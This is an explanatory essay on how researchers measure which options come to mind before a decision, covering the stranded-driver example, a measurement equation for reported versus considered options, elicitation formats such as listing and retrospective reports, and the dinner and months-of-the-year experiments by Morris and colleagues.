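# Measuring which options come to mind, in people and in language-model agents

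## What an option-generation experiment tries to measure

Option generation is the step before a choice in which some actions come to mind and the rest do not. It limits the choice, since nobody can choose an action that never occurred to them. *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, a paper on open-ended decisions, notes that classical models of decision-making largely leave this step out. Experimenters have mostly left it out too, by supplying the options, such as buttons to press or objects to pick from. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) objected that people are seldom given a list of options in everyday life. Someone who has just missed a train, for example, has to think up ways to spend the wait. Option generation also matters for a language-model agent (a language model that plans and acts over several steps, usually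 with tools), because the action it takes may not reveal which other plans it considered.

A driver whose car breaks down on the way to the airport could call a taxi, sell the car in exchange for a ride, hijack a passing car, or try to levitate. The psychologist Jonathan Phillips gives this example in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (2017). He remarks that most of us would immediately think of a taxi, a friend or public transport, although the list of things we could in principle consider is endless. In *Naturalistic action sampling as foraging in the option space*, Dracheva and Phillips later gave people a version of the story and three minutes to list as many actions as they could. One participant's list included "Call Uber", "Hitch-hike" and "Try to walk to the airport".

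### Terms

The option space is all the actions the driver could take, whether or not she thinks of them. The consideration set is the handful that come to mind during this one decision, including those she rejects at once. Option generation produces the consideration set from the option space, and the driver then chooses one option from that set.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues put this in symbols in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. The possible actions are A = {A₁, A₂, … A_N}, the consideration set is a subset of A with K members, and the person chooses one of the K. In their experiments, people typically reported having considered between two and four actions.

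Levitation doesn't fit this notation well, because the driver cannot levitate, so levitating is not in A, but the idea can still occur to her. Kalis and colleagues allow for such cases by defining an option as a mental representation of a candidate for action. In their example, someone who thinks of going to the Rijksmuseum tomorrow, not knowing that it will be closed, has generated an option with zero feasibility. *Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract in philosophy, sets a stricter condition, under which a course of behaviour is an option only if the agent believes it is feasible for herself. Under that condition, a driver who pictures herself floating over the traffic without believing she could do it has not generated an option. Morris and colleagues asked their participants for anything that came to mind, even if they rejected it quickly. This looser definition suits measurement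 better, because the experimenter doesn't need to know whether the driver believed each idea was feasible.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as one option. Kalis and colleagues found a study of police officers in which "I think the suspect has a gun" counted as an option, and basketball research in which the options were different velocities, angles and spins for a throw. In the airport case, "get a lift", "phone a friend" and "phone my sister" could be three options or one, and every percentage in this field depends on how researchers count options.

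### Four things that are easy to confuse

Experimenters can't observe a consideration set directly, so they infer it from a list, a rating or a choice. In doing so, they can easily confuse four different facts about an action: that it came to mind, that the person weighed it, that she reported it, and that she judges it possible when somebody else names it. Each of the first three can be true without the one that follows it.

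A car slows down beside the stranded driver, and she briefly thinks of hijacking it. The thought passes before she considers whether it would work or what would happen to the person at the wheel, so the option has come to mind without her weighing it.

Another driver seriously considers selling her car to a passer-by, since the car is old, the flight matters, and someone might well accept. She decides against it and calls a taxi. When a researcher later asks which options occurred to her, she mentions the taxi, a friend and the bus. She may have left out selling the car because it now sounds foolish or because she has forgotten it, but in either case the data omit an option she considered.

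People can also report options they do not think are possible. Dracheva and Phillips paid participants extra for each option after the seventh. This is a sensible way to keep people going, but a participant short of ideas might type "levitate" for the bonus, even though she would say no if asked separately whether the driver could levitate.

The most damaging confusion is the reverse one, inferring that an option came to mind because someone judges it possible. Almost anyone who stops to think will agree that the driver could hijack a car. In Phillips and Cushman (2017), *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, participants rarely called immoral or irrational actions impossible when they had time to reflect, but did so almost 40% of the time when they had only a second and a half to answer. In both conditions, however, the experimenter had already named the action.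 A slow "yes" about hijacking is therefore good evidence that a person recognises it as something a driver could do, but hardly any evidence that they would have thought of it at the roadside.

### The measurement equation

The gap between thinking of an option and reporting it can be put exactly. Let *p* be the share of people who report an option, *c* the chance that it came to mind, *r* the chance of reporting it if it did, and *f* the chance of reporting it if it did not. Then

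p = c·r + (1 − c)·f

A share *c* of the participants thought of the hijacking, and a fraction *r* of them report it. Of the remaining 1 − *c*, a fraction *f* report it anyway, for instance because the request for a list gave them the idea. The total share who report it is therefore *p* = *cr* + (1 − *c*)*f*, which holds under any theory of the mind. But the experiment measures only *p*, which is not enough to determine the three unknowns *c*, *r* and *f*.

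Suppose 1,000 people read the airport story and 40 of them report the hijacking, so *p* is 4%. Assume for now that nobody reports an option that had not occurred to them, so *f* = 0 and *p* = *c*·*r*. If only those 40 people thought of hijacking, *c* is 4% and *r* is 100%. If 200 people thought of it and one in five reported it, *c* and *r* are both 20%. If 800 people thought of it and one in twenty reported it, *c* is 80% and *r* is 5%. The researcher would record the same data in all three cases.

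With *f* at zero the 4% is at least a floor: *c* cannot be lower, because *r* cannot exceed 100%. Once *f* is above zero the floor drops. Rearranging the equation gives

c = (p − f) / (r − f)

whenever *r* and *f* differ. If 2% of the people who never thought of hijacking report it all the same, and everyone who did think of it reports it, *c* comes out at 2/98, or about 2%. If *f* is 4%, the whole result could arise with nobody having thought of hijacking before the researcher asked. And if *r* and *f* are equal, *p* has the same value whatever *c* is, so the reports carry no information about what came to mind.

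Comparing two options, or the same option under two sets of instructions, isolates *c* only if *r* and *f* are the same in both cases. That is not a safe assumption when one option is an ordinary action and the other is a crime. Suppose 80% of people report the taxi and 4% report the hijacking, with *f* still at zero. If people report every option they think of, the taxi came to mind twenty times as often. If they always report the taxi but report the hijacking only one time in five, the taxi came to mind four times as often. If they report the hijacking one time in twenty, the two came to mind equally often. Similarly, if new instructions raise reports of hijacking from 4% to 8%, twice as many people may have thought of it, or the same people may have become twice as likely to report it.

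A low *r* can have more than one cause. The second driver, who considered selling her car, might have withheld that option or forgotten it. Morris and colleagues collected retrospective reports (lists, made after the choice, of every option that came to mind before it) and acknowledged that people's memory of their own decisions may be imperfect. Reassuring participants that they can be frank would not help them remember.

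### From shopping lists to everyday problems

The idea of a consideration set came to psychology from consumer research. Morris and colleagues credit the term to Howard and Sheth (1969). They cite Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990) for the finding that such sets are small and for the theory that one could predict a shopper's set from the products' expected utility. The full range of products exists whether or not the shopper notices it, and a researcher can list it.

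The same is true of chess, where the rules fix the legal moves and a strong player or a computer can rate each one. Klein and colleagues (1995) studied skilled chess players, and Johnson and Raab (2003) studied option generation in sport. Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022), in *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, conclude from this work that the first move an expert thinks of is often the best one and that options tend to get worse as more of them arrive. They then looked for the same pattern in problems with no list of legal moves, such as a friend whose arm is trapped in a crevice on a hike. Across three studies, 477 people wrote down six or eight options for each problem, in order. On average, people rated their own earlier options higher, and a language model's scores for how positive the wording was also fell with position in the list. The very high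 correlations they report are between position and an average over all participants, with only six or eight positions to correlate, so they describe the typical list and would hide much of the variation between people.

In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed work from across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the possible actions people consider by default are those that are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They proposed that this bias exists because it helps with decisions. An option's general value, which researchers also call cached value, is how good it has usually been, whatever the present situation. Its context-specific value is how good it is now. On the day of a taxi strike, calling a taxi keeps its high general value but has almost no context-specific value, so on this account it should still be among the first options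 a stranded driver thinks of and among the first she discards.

A simulation by Morris and colleagues gives a fairly clear reason why a mind would favor generally valuable actions when generating options. Their agent calls actions to mind with probability proportional to general value, then picks one of them with probability proportional to context-specific value. It has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up a general value takes no time, working out a context-specific value takes one unit, and performing an action takes 25. The agent can act once, perfectly, if it evaluates everything, or 41 times, often badly, if it relies on general value alone. Whenever the two kinds of value were imperfectly correlated, the agent earned the most by considering between 2 and 12 actions. Choosing those few by general value also did far better than choosing them at random. These results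 depend on the assumed times, and evaluating every action was much less wasteful when there were only 20. The simulation gives a reason to expect the bias in people but doesn't show that they have it.

Some later work has questioned this claim. According to Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind*, Jonathan Phillips himself, with Tracey Mills, ran seven experiments with over 2,000 people and found that what comes to mind from a category depends on where it lies in a space of many features, not on how valuable or familiar it is. But the categories were things like zoo animals and vegetables, and naming a vegetable is different from deciding what to do, so the two results may be compatible. In *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2024) question the claim differently, asking whether low-value options are sometimes better to think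 about and whether people adjust accordingly.

### What a missing hijacking could mean

Hijacking a car is rare and usually a terrible idea, so on the 2019 account few people should mention it. This prediction doesn't require a separate moral filter, because selling the car for a ride is merely irrational and few people should mention that either. If an experimenter does find that few people mention hijacking, at least three explanations fit the result.

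One explanation is that the driver never thought of the hijacking. Phillips wrote that people treat only a small subset of what is technically possible as real possibilities from the start, rather than beginning with everything and ruling things out. *The psychological representation of modality* (2018) goes further and holds that constraints such as morality work at a non-conscious level and "inflexibly exclude possibilities from consideration" ("modality" is the philosopher's word for what is possible or necessary). If this bold claim is right, it has a testable consequence. The hijacking should tend not to come to mind even when the driver can see, on reflection, that there is no reason to leave it out, as when a friend asks her for the worst ideas she can come up with.

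The driver may instead have thought of a hijacking and dropped the idea. Kalis and colleagues suggest that some evaluation may already take place while options are forming, in which case she could have rejected the hijacking almost as soon as she thought of it. *Options as mentalia* illustrates the distinction with one person who cannot imagine becoming a doctor and another who can, but does not regard it as feasible for someone like her. Both leave medicine off the list. Under the looser definition, a hijacking that the driver thought of and dropped was in the consideration set, however briefly, and so counts towards *c*, though she might not be able to recall it a minute later.

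Or she generated the hijacking option and remembers it, but does not report it. She may be following a reporting norm, an unspoken rule about which thoughts are relevant or proper to mention. The researcher presumably wants useful suggestions, and hijacking is not useful. Or she may be showing social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The two motives predict slightly different omissions. A norm about usefulness should remove levitation as well as hijacking, but social desirability bias gives her no reason to omit levitation, since thinking of it is not shameful. Researchers have ways to elicit withheld answers, but they cannot tell from the list alone whether anything was withheld. Each of the three explanations could be true of some of the 960 people in the hypothetical experiment who did not mention hijacking.

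## Collecting the options people think of

How many people mention the hijacking depends partly on how the researcher asks. Someone given three minutes and a bonus for extra ideas will write down options that someone given twenty seconds to pick a way to the airport never thinks of. Both lists are valid, but they measure different things, and the design of the task determines which one the researcher gets.

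### Setting up the task

The researcher first chooses a scenario. An open problem like the broken-down car resembles real decisions, but nobody knows all the possible options, so the researcher can't say what a participant failed to think of. In some experiments, Morris and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having people choose among the twelve months of the year. But the months already have a familiar order. Nelle and Cushman (2022), in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*, reanalysed answers from the months task and found that 14% of participants had gone through the months in strict calendar order. About 31% had started with January, compared with the 8% expected if every month were equally likely to come first. In their own experiment, they instead used thirteen unrelated nouns, which participants first had to memorise.

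Next, the researcher has to choose whether to ask people to make a decision or just list options. People making a decision can stop once they think of an option that will do, while people listing options continue until they run out of time, ideas or patience. For example, a driver who thinks of taking a taxi may stop before thinking of hitch-hiking, but a participant asked to fill a page would probably think of both.

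Time limits in these studies range from five seconds to six minutes. A short limit gives people less time to reconsider their answers but also cuts off slow typists. The number of answer spaces can also affect responses, because blank lines suggest how many answers the researcher wants. Srinivasan and colleagues had people write six or eight options, while Morris and colleagues provided eight spaces and told people they didn't have to use them all.

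Small differences in wording can change what is being asked. "What could the driver do?" is about the option space, "What would you do?" is about the choice, and only "What came to mind while you were deciding?" is about the consideration set. Researchers can collect the list during the decision, which may alter the decision, or afterwards, which relies on memory.

### Listing as many options as possible

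Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, gave 141 undergraduates three problems: parking in a city centre, raising money for a children's charity that had lost its public funding, and saving energy at home. Participants had six minutes per problem, wrote each option on a new line, and were encouraged to keep searching even when they felt they had run out. Afterwards they picked the best of their own options.

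Two raters then sorted the options into categories and scored each option's usefulness from 1 to 7. They counted new car parks "outside the center" and "in non-central areas" as one option, and discarded answers such as "I don't care about this problem", which made up fewer than 2% of the total. The raters agreed well about categories, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.85 in a sample of 20 participants, and reasonably well about usefulness.

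However, the length of a list depends on the person as well as the problem. People who listed more options for one problem tended to list more for another (correlations of 0.35 to 0.52), even though parking and charity fund-raising have little in common. The best predictor of list length was ideation fluency, the ability to produce many ideas on request. Del Missier and colleagues measured it with the alternative uses test, which gives people three minutes to write down uses for an object such as a brick. After they controlled for memory, mental control, reasoning, verbal fluency and knowledge of the subject, ideation fluency explained a further 19% of the variation in list length for parking, 14% for fund-raising and 17% for energy saving. The basic cognitive tests, including memory, had explained only 2% to 5%.

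Some of that result may come from the format. Like the three problems, the alternative uses test is a timed, written listing task, and participants did both in the same session. They took the verbal fluency tests aloud, in a separate session up to three weeks later. Someone willing to keep writing in the first session would have scored highly on both the alternative uses test and the problems, so the 14% to 19% probably partly reflects persistence.

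Memory may also matter more than these figures suggest. Leder and colleagues (2018), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Option Generation in Everyday Life Decision-Making*, tested 157 people on everyday scenarios and found that working memory capacity predicted option generation, as did verbal fluency, ideation fluency and processing speed. Working memory is the ability to hold and update information while using it. Del Missier and colleagues tested it too, but their test's reliability was only 0.44, which would make a real effect hard to detect. Both studies linked ideation fluency to option generation, and neither gives much reason to think that a long list of options mainly reflects what a person has stored in long-term memory.

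Character and mood also affect the content of a list. *Risk preferences in option generation*, which used loosely defined situations much like the airport story, reports that people more inclined to take risks generated more risky options, and that the riskiness of the options was related to how people felt at the time. If one group mentions hijacking twice as often as another, the first group might be bolder or in a different mood, or it might write longer lists, with hijacking near the bottom.

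Longer lists also make quality harder to measure. In the study by Del Missier and colleagues, people who wrote more options tended to have a better best option in two of the three problems, but the average quality of their options tended to be lower in two of the three. Whether people who list more options appear to have better or worse ideas can therefore depend on whether an experimenter reports the best option or the average. The number of options had no significant correlation with the quality of the option people chose.

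This format asks people to search for ideas instead of making a decision, and it doesn't show when they would normally have stopped. The first two or three entries probably come closest to a consideration set. The format works well for finding out what people can come up with, for instance when a researcher needs a pool of actions for a later experiment.

### Naming the first thing that comes to mind

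A much quicker method is to ask for a single answer. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, showed 100 people phrases such as "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day" and asked for the first number that came to mind. A clock counted down from five seconds, but late answers were still accepted. Each person answered 20 of 40 phrases, on topics from sugary drinks to parking tickets. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount.

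For television, the mean estimate of the average was 3.38 hours, the mean ideal was 1.63, and the mean first number to come to mind was 2.87. The first number fell between the average and the ideal in 26 of the 40 domains, about twice as many as the researchers expected by chance. In a regression on logarithms, a 10% higher average went with a first number about 8% higher, while a 10% higher ideal went with one only about 2% higher. Among the exceptions was the number of drinks a "frat bro" has in a weekend. People put the average at about 11 and the ideal at under 7, but the first number to come to mind was nearly 16, perhaps because the phrase calls up a stereotype.

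The wording may partly explain why the first numbers were pulled toward the ideal. The first-number phrase and the question about ideals both ended in "for a person to watch", while the question about averages asked how many hours "a person watches". Some people may have read "hours of TV for a person to watch" as a request for a recommendation and given one.

A second experiment, with 400 people and an invented hobby called flubbing, avoids most of this problem. Participants saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, one person at a time, with a health grade from A+ to D- for each amount. Half the participants were told that doctors recommend as much flubbing as possible, and the other half were told that anything beyond a few minutes a week is dangerous. The amounts formed either one cluster around 45 minutes or two clusters around 35 and 75, and they were the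 same whichever health story participants had read. The experimenters then asked, without warning, for the first number of minutes of flubbing that came to mind.

The first numbers people gave averaged 60.47 minutes when flubbing was healthy and 33.78 when it was dangerous, a gap of about 27 minutes. When the experimenters then asked for the average amount people had seen, the gap was only about 9 minutes. These estimates should not have differed at all, since the amounts were the same in both cases, but people's first answers may have influenced their estimates.

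Bear and colleagues also asked how frequency and goodness combine. They might add up, so that an amount could come to mind because it was common or because it was healthy. Or they might multiply, so that it would usually have to be both. The multiplying model is

P(x) ∝ Stat(x) · Ideal(x) + C

where P(x) is the chance that x minutes comes to mind, Stat(x) is how common that amount was, Ideal(x) is how good it was, and C is a small constant that gives every amount some chance. When flubbing was healthy, the best-fitting version set Ideal(x) to e^(0.084(x − 80)) + 0.047 for amounts below 80 minutes, and to 1 from there up. At 75 minutes that comes to about 0.70, and at 35 minutes to about 0.07. Since the two clusters were equally common, 75 should come to mind roughly ten times as often as 35, leaving C aside. The multiplying model fitted the answers far better than the adding model, even though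 the adding model had two extra parameters to adjust.

A follow-up with 101 people checked whether any extra label would have the same effect. The labels described how healthy each amount was in one condition and the altitude at which people had flubbed in the other. The first numbers people gave averaged 34.59 with the health labels and 41.16 with the altitude labels. The difference was in the expected direction, but the evidence for it was modest (*p* = .038), and the follow-up repeated only one of the four original conditions.

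One number per person cannot show whether Bear and colleagues are right that people sample from a distribution. The same histogram could arise if each participant had one fixed answer that came to mind every time, and these answers differed between participants. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to ask the same person repeatedly, but the person would remember their earlier answers, which could affect the later ones.

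In *The Development of the “First Thing That Comes to Mind”* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2025), 397 children aged four to nine and 189 adults took part in two experiments about a fictional tool that was better or worse depending on its length. The experimenters asked for the first length that came to mind and for a prediction about a tool picked at random. In the first experiment, the first lengths that came to adults' minds leaned towards the ideal, but their predictions did not, so the adults had not simply misremembered which lengths were common. Children aged six to nine leaned towards the ideal in both kinds of answer.

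The study's *Supplementary tables* give the means for the younger children, aged four and five, who answered on a slider. For the first thing that came to mind, their mean answer was 68.31 when the ideal was high and 22.79 when it was low, a gap of about 46 points. For the random tool, the means were 65.30 and 45.29, a gap of about 20. The children's answers varied a great deal, with standard deviations of around 30 points.

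In their second experiment, Kominsky and colleagues told participants either only which lengths were better or only which were worse. The first lengths that came to mind leaned towards the ideal for both children and adults when they heard "better", but for neither group when they heard "worse". This is some evidence against the idea that bad options stay out of mind because they are bad, which predicts that people would think less of lengths they had learned were worse. A tool's length isn't a moral matter, so immoral options such as hijacking may work differently. Still, scenario writers should expect warning against one option to have a different effect from recommending another.

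The first-answer format hardly disturbs a train of thought, since people report only one step of it, but it misses everything after that step. If a researcher asked a thousand people for the first way to get to the airport that came to mind, for example, most would say a taxi, and an option that always came to mind second would never appear in the data.

### Thinking aloud

The driver could instead say every thought aloud as it comes to her while a researcher records it. This captures options that she would have forgotten a minute later and the order in which they occurred to her. Del Missier and colleagues suggest recording people's speech this way to find out which strategies they use to come up with options.

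Morris and colleagues chose not to collect thoughts in real time, to avoid interfering with the decision. They didn't measure how large the interference would be, but it could arise in two ways. Speech is slower than thought, so the idea of hijacking could come and go while the driver is still talking about taxis. And if she does say "I could hijack that car" out loud, she will probably feel she has to add something, such as why she won't, when in silence she might have dropped the idea without weighing it.

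Researchers can partly check whether talking while deciding changes the decision by having a second group decide silently. If the two groups choose differently, talking has changed the decision. If they choose the same things, the result is less informative, because people can consider quite different options and still make the same choice, such as calling a taxi.

### Reporting after the choice

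In the remaining format, participants make a decision without interruption and then report the options they thought of. Morris and colleagues used it in all their experiments. In a typical one, participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and immediately after answering they saw a page with eight spaces for the foods they had thought of. According to the instructions, they could include foods they had immediately realised weren't good options, and they didn't have to fill every space. The instructions also read: "Don't make up foods that you could have thought of, but didn't".

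Inviting people to include options they rejected should raise *r* (true reports) in the measurement equation, and telling them not to invent options should lower *f* (false reports). The question uses "considered" and then "came to mind" as if they meant the same thing, but someone who thought of oysters for half a second might say that oysters came to mind without having considered them. The explicit invitation to include rejected foods probably clears this up for most people.

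Morris and colleagues tested the measure in a pilot with 599 people, who imagined that someone had offered to cook them any meal they wanted. Participants had 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to name a meal and then filled in the eight spaces. They reported 3.7 foods on average, close to the size of consideration sets in earlier consumer research. Each extra second of deciding time was associated with 0.036 more foods, or about 0.7 more between the shortest and longest limits (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.2).

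Passing this test is only weak support for a measure, though failing it would be a serious problem, since people surely think of more meals in 25 seconds than in 5. If people forgot half of what they thought of, their reports would still grow with the time they had, but at half the true rate. If they barely remembered the decision, they might reconstruct it, reasoning that in 25 seconds they must have thought of several things. This would also produce longer lists after longer decisions. The mean of 3.7 doesn't show that the reports are accurate either, because someone who faces eight blanks and has no clear memory might well fill about half of them. The pilot also counts foods without checking their identity, so a participant who thought of pizza, curry and steak but reported pizza, soup and pasta would get the same score as one who reported all three correctly.

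The second experiment by Nelle and Cushman provides a harder test of whether people report every option they considered. Participants chose a word from a list they had memorised, then reported all the words they had considered. The chosen word must have come to mind, but 25 of 195 participants (13%) left it out. Some may have thought the question was only about the other words. Even so, people probably don't report options that crossed their minds only briefly any more reliably than the one they chose.

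For the months task, Morris and colleagues instead showed participants each month in random order and asked, yes or no, whether it had come to mind. They explained that most people can't get through all the months in the time allowed, so nobody needed to feel bad about saying no, and that the answers wouldn't affect the bonus. Recognising a month is easier than recalling it, which should reduce forgetting. But it also raises the risk of false reports, since a month can seem familiar simply because it is on the screen. This method also requires a short, complete list of options. In the airport story, asking "Did you think of hijacking a car?" would itself bring that option to mind.

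Asking people to report their options after they decide disturbs the decision least, provided that they don't expect the question. Someone who has been through one round may start keeping track of their options in the next. Later reports also miss options that people have forgotten or prefer not to share.

### When people stop looking

Nelle and Cushman argue that people build the consideration set as they go, by thinking of an option, judging it, and then deciding whether to look for another. The work described above instead treats the set as having a fixed size that researchers can record.

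Their model compares the best option so far with the likely gain from one more. Let V be the value of the best option so far and c the cost of evaluating another. If only one option is left, with unknown value X, it is worth a look when

E[max(V, X)] > V + c

The left side is the value a person can expect after looking, given that she can fall back on V. Suppose X is equally likely to be 4 or 16, and c is 1. If the best option so far is worth 10, looking leads to either 10 or 16, an average of 13, which is more than 10 + 1. If the best so far is worth 15, looking leads to 15 or 16, an average of 15.5, which is less than 15 + 1. So the same unknown option is worth considering after a mediocre idea but not after a good one. The calculation becomes very hard when many options are left. Nelle and Cushman use the model to find a pattern that would reveal this kind of stopping, but they don't claim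 that people do the calculation.

If people stop when they think of a good option, the last option should tend to be better than the ones before it. If they instead fix the number of options in advance and think of promising ones first, the last should tend to be the worst. Nelle and Cushman tested this with 811 people who had named the month whose third letter is closest to "z" and then listed, in order, the months they had considered. People were about 7% more likely to stop after a month for each letter closer its third letter was to "z", so a difference of ten letters roughly doubled the chance of stopping. The figure was 6% in the experiment with memorised nouns, where half the participants were aiming for "a" instead.

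The evidence depends on people correctly remembering the order in which options came to mind. A participant who sees her answer as the end of her thinking may list it last even if it came to mind earlier. Since the answer is usually the best word on the list, this would produce the same pattern. Recording people as they think aloud could settle this. Still, the idea that people look further when their early ideas are poor is plausible in its own right, and it fits both experiments.

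Johnson and Raab found that people who generated a single option tended to have better options than people who generated several, which seemed to support taking the first idea that comes to mind. Nelle and Cushman point out that people may instead stop because they have thought of something good, and continue when they haven't. If so, telling those who would continue to stop after one idea would leave them with a poor one.

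Requiring a fixed number of answers hides where people would have stopped on their own. The decline in quality that Srinivasan and colleagues found had little chance of ending in a rise, because the experimenters had decided where people would stop. Eight optional spaces are better because people can stop early. In the dinner experiments, relatively few people reported more than five foods, so the upper limit can't have cut off many lists. If the researcher requires eight answers, a driver who would have called a taxi and stopped there has to find seven more. She may list hijacking by her sixth answer, and it will then count as an option that came to mind, although she would never have thought of it at the roadside.

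## Working out how likely an option was to come to mind

Even a list with nothing forgotten, withheld or made up contains only the options that people thought of. Suppose that stranded drivers list 90 different lawful actions and 10 different crimes between them. If the option space holds 900 lawful actions and 100 crimes, the drivers thought of one in ten of each kind, and the lists show no bias against crime. If it holds 100 of each, a given lawful action was, on average, nine times as likely to come to mind as a given crime. The lists are identical in both cases, so a researcher also needs the denominator, the number of options of each kind that the drivers could have thought of.

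### Reasoning backwards from a list of dinners

Morris and colleagues faced this problem in their dinner experiments. In Study 1, 202 people (185 after exclusions) imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They chose a dinner, reported the foods that had come to mind, and rated each food from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and for how good it would be that night. The restrictions were meant to separate general value from context-specific value, and they did, since the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.07).

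Of the foods they listed, 66% were above the midpoint in general value and 13% were below it, a ratio of about 5 to 1. This doesn't yet mean that a good food is five times as likely to come to mind as a bad one. The 66% is the chance that a listed food is good, and the researcher wants the chance that a good food is listed. Bayes' rule connects the two. If L means that a food is on the list,

P(L | good) = P(good | L) · P(L) / P(good)

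Here P(good | L) is the 66%, P(L) is the share of all foods that are on the list, and P(good) is the share of all foods that are good. Nobody knows the last two. But the same equation holds for bad foods, and dividing one equation by the other removes P(L):

P(L | good) / P(L | bad) = [P(good | L) / P(bad | L)] × [P(bad) / P(good)]

The first bracket is 66/13, or about 5.1. The second, the missing denominator, equals 1 if good and bad foods are equally numerous, and the advantage of good foods is then about 5 to 1. If there are three good foods for every bad one, the advantage falls to about 1.7 to 1, and if there are five, it almost disappears.

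Morris and colleagues randomly assigned the remaining 21% of foods, which sat exactly at the midpoint, to "high" or "low". That makes the split roughly 76 to 24, a little over 3 to 1, so three good foods for every bad one would be enough to remove nearly all of the advantage.

Their calculation assumes that the four combinations of high or low general value with high or low context-specific value are equally common among all foods, which fixes the denominator in Bayes' rule. It also assumes that nothing else connected with these values affects whether a food comes to mind. Bayes' rule holds without this second assumption, but the result is then little evidence about causes. For example, pizza might come to mind because people like it or because they often see it advertised. If companies mostly advertise popular foods, the calculation would attribute the effect of advertising to liking.

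The supplement to the study gives conflicting reasons for thinking that equal numbers are a safe assumption. One passage suggests that values are usually right-skewed, with many mediocre options and a few excellent ones, which would make the calculation understate the advantage of good foods. A later passage describes food values as probably left-skewed, with more foods above average than below, and calls the assumption conservative for that reason, but left skew would make the calculation overstate the advantage. The rating scale makes the assumption somewhat more plausible. Its midpoint was labeled "this food is average for me", so people who took the label literally should have put roughly as many foods above it as below. However, people rating four foods they have just thought of may not compare them with the hundreds of others.

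The same assumption affects the comparison between the two kinds of value. In the regression, high general value raised a combination's share of the listed foods by 26 percentage points, compared with only 8.5 points for high context-specific value. Morris and colleagues conclude that the options people generate depend mostly on general value. However, few foods are dry, soft and seedless. Of the listed foods, 49% were above the midpoint for the situation and 33% were below it, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. If unsuitable foods were three times as numerous as suitable ones, each suitable food would be about 4.5 times as likely to be listed as each unsuitable one, close to the 5 to 1 ratio for general value. People may have been searching for dry, soft food much more effectively than the regression implies.

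None of this affects the result for choice, because the researchers know the whole set people chose from. Of the foods people chose, 85% were above the midpoint in value for the situation and 3% were below it. A food's general value made no clear difference to which of the considered foods people picked.

Two follow-ups gave similar results under the same assumptions. In Study 2, 90 people planned a meal for a friend on crutches with similar restrictions, and what came to mind again depended more on how much they themselves liked a food than on whether it suited the friend. In Study 3, 105 people also rated how often they ate each food. Liking predicted what came to mind better than frequency, with a coefficient of 0.13 against 0.047. But the calculation had to assume that all eight combinations of liking, suitability and frequency were equally common. That is hard to believe, because people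 mostly eat what they like, and liking and frequency had a correlation of 0.58 among the listed foods.

*Retrieval-constrained valuation* avoids the guesswork by measuring value and ease of recall separately, for a fixed set of goods. Its researchers had 2,811 people pick a favourite in categories such as fruit and fast-food chains, either from a menu on the screen or without one. Another 256 people listed as many members of each category as they could. The choices from the menu show what people prefer when they can see everything, and the lists show what they can recall. To predict the choices people make without a menu, the model adds up, over every set m of items that could come to mind,

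P(choose i) ∝ Σ P(recall m) · P(choose i | m)

Suppose that 90% of people think of one burger chain and 30% think of another, independently, and that two-thirds of those who think of both prefer the less familiar one. Then 27% think of both, 63% think only of the familiar chain and 3% think only of the other. Among people who think of at least one, about 77% choose the familiar chain, although most would have chosen the other from a menu. In the real data, people chose McDonald's more often without a menu, and the model explained on average 94% of the variation in choice shares. The method requires a category whose members researchers can list, so it cannot be used for the airport story. Recall and value were also correlated in every category (0.42 to 0.84), and researchers cannot tell from the data whether people recall some goods more easily because they value them.

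### Twelve months with random values

The months task, which Morris and colleagues used in Studies 4 to 7, has a known set of twelve possible options. Before the question about third letters, participants made 132 choices between pairs of months, where each month was worth from 1 to 12 points. The experimenters assigned the points at random for each participant and told everyone that the later question was unrelated to the points. If general value affects which options come to mind, months worth more points should still come to mind more often.

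Random assignment also controls for other influences on what comes to mind. May might come to mind easily because its name is short, but it was worth 12 points to some people and 1 point to others, so the length of its name can't create a link between points and coming to mind. Months whose third letter is late in the alphabet also tended to come to mind more often, but a month's third letter is the same for everybody. Morris and colleagues therefore decline to interpret this result, since the cause could be anything else about those months.

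The effect of points was small. In Study 4, with 324 people after exclusions, each extra point multiplied the odds of a month coming to mind by about 1.03. The best month was worth eleven points more than the worst, so its odds were about 1.4 times as high. If the worst month came to mind for 40% of people, the best would come to mind for about 49%. Study 5, a preregistered replication with 373 people, found a smaller effect, equivalent to a rise from 40% to about 46%. The planned one-tailed test gave *p* = .023.

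People had also chosen the high-value months more often during training, so repetition might have caused the effect. Study 6 tested this with months that were all worth 8 points but were offered with different alternatives, so people chose some about 13 times and others about 6. The frequently chosen months were not significantly more likely to come to mind. The effect of value appeared again among the months with unequal points.

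When the researchers combined the three studies, they found that the very worst months also came to mind more often than the general trend predicted. If the same is true of dreadful options in real life, a driver might think of a hijacking even though its general value is low. The months task is only weak evidence for this, because losing a few points is very different from committing a violent crime.

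Study 7 tested whether people think of extreme options instead of good ones. Half of the 1,787 participants learned months worth 1 to 12 points, and the other half learned months that lost them 1 to 12 points. If people think of the values furthest from zero, the months with the largest losses should have come to mind most often in the second group, but value had no detectable effect there in either direction. In the gains group, each step up in value again multiplied the odds by about 1.02. The confidence interval for losses excludes a reversed effect as large as the one for gains, so extremity can't be the whole explanation. But the study doesn't show that value guides option generation when all the options are bad. Morris and colleagues suggest that a tendency to think of good options and a tendency to think of extreme ones may have cancelled out, or that only gains matter.

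The researchers excluded 35% to 38% of participants in each of the four studies, under rules they had set in advance. One rule excluded anyone who picked the better month in fewer than 70% of training trials, so the results mostly describe people who had learned the values.

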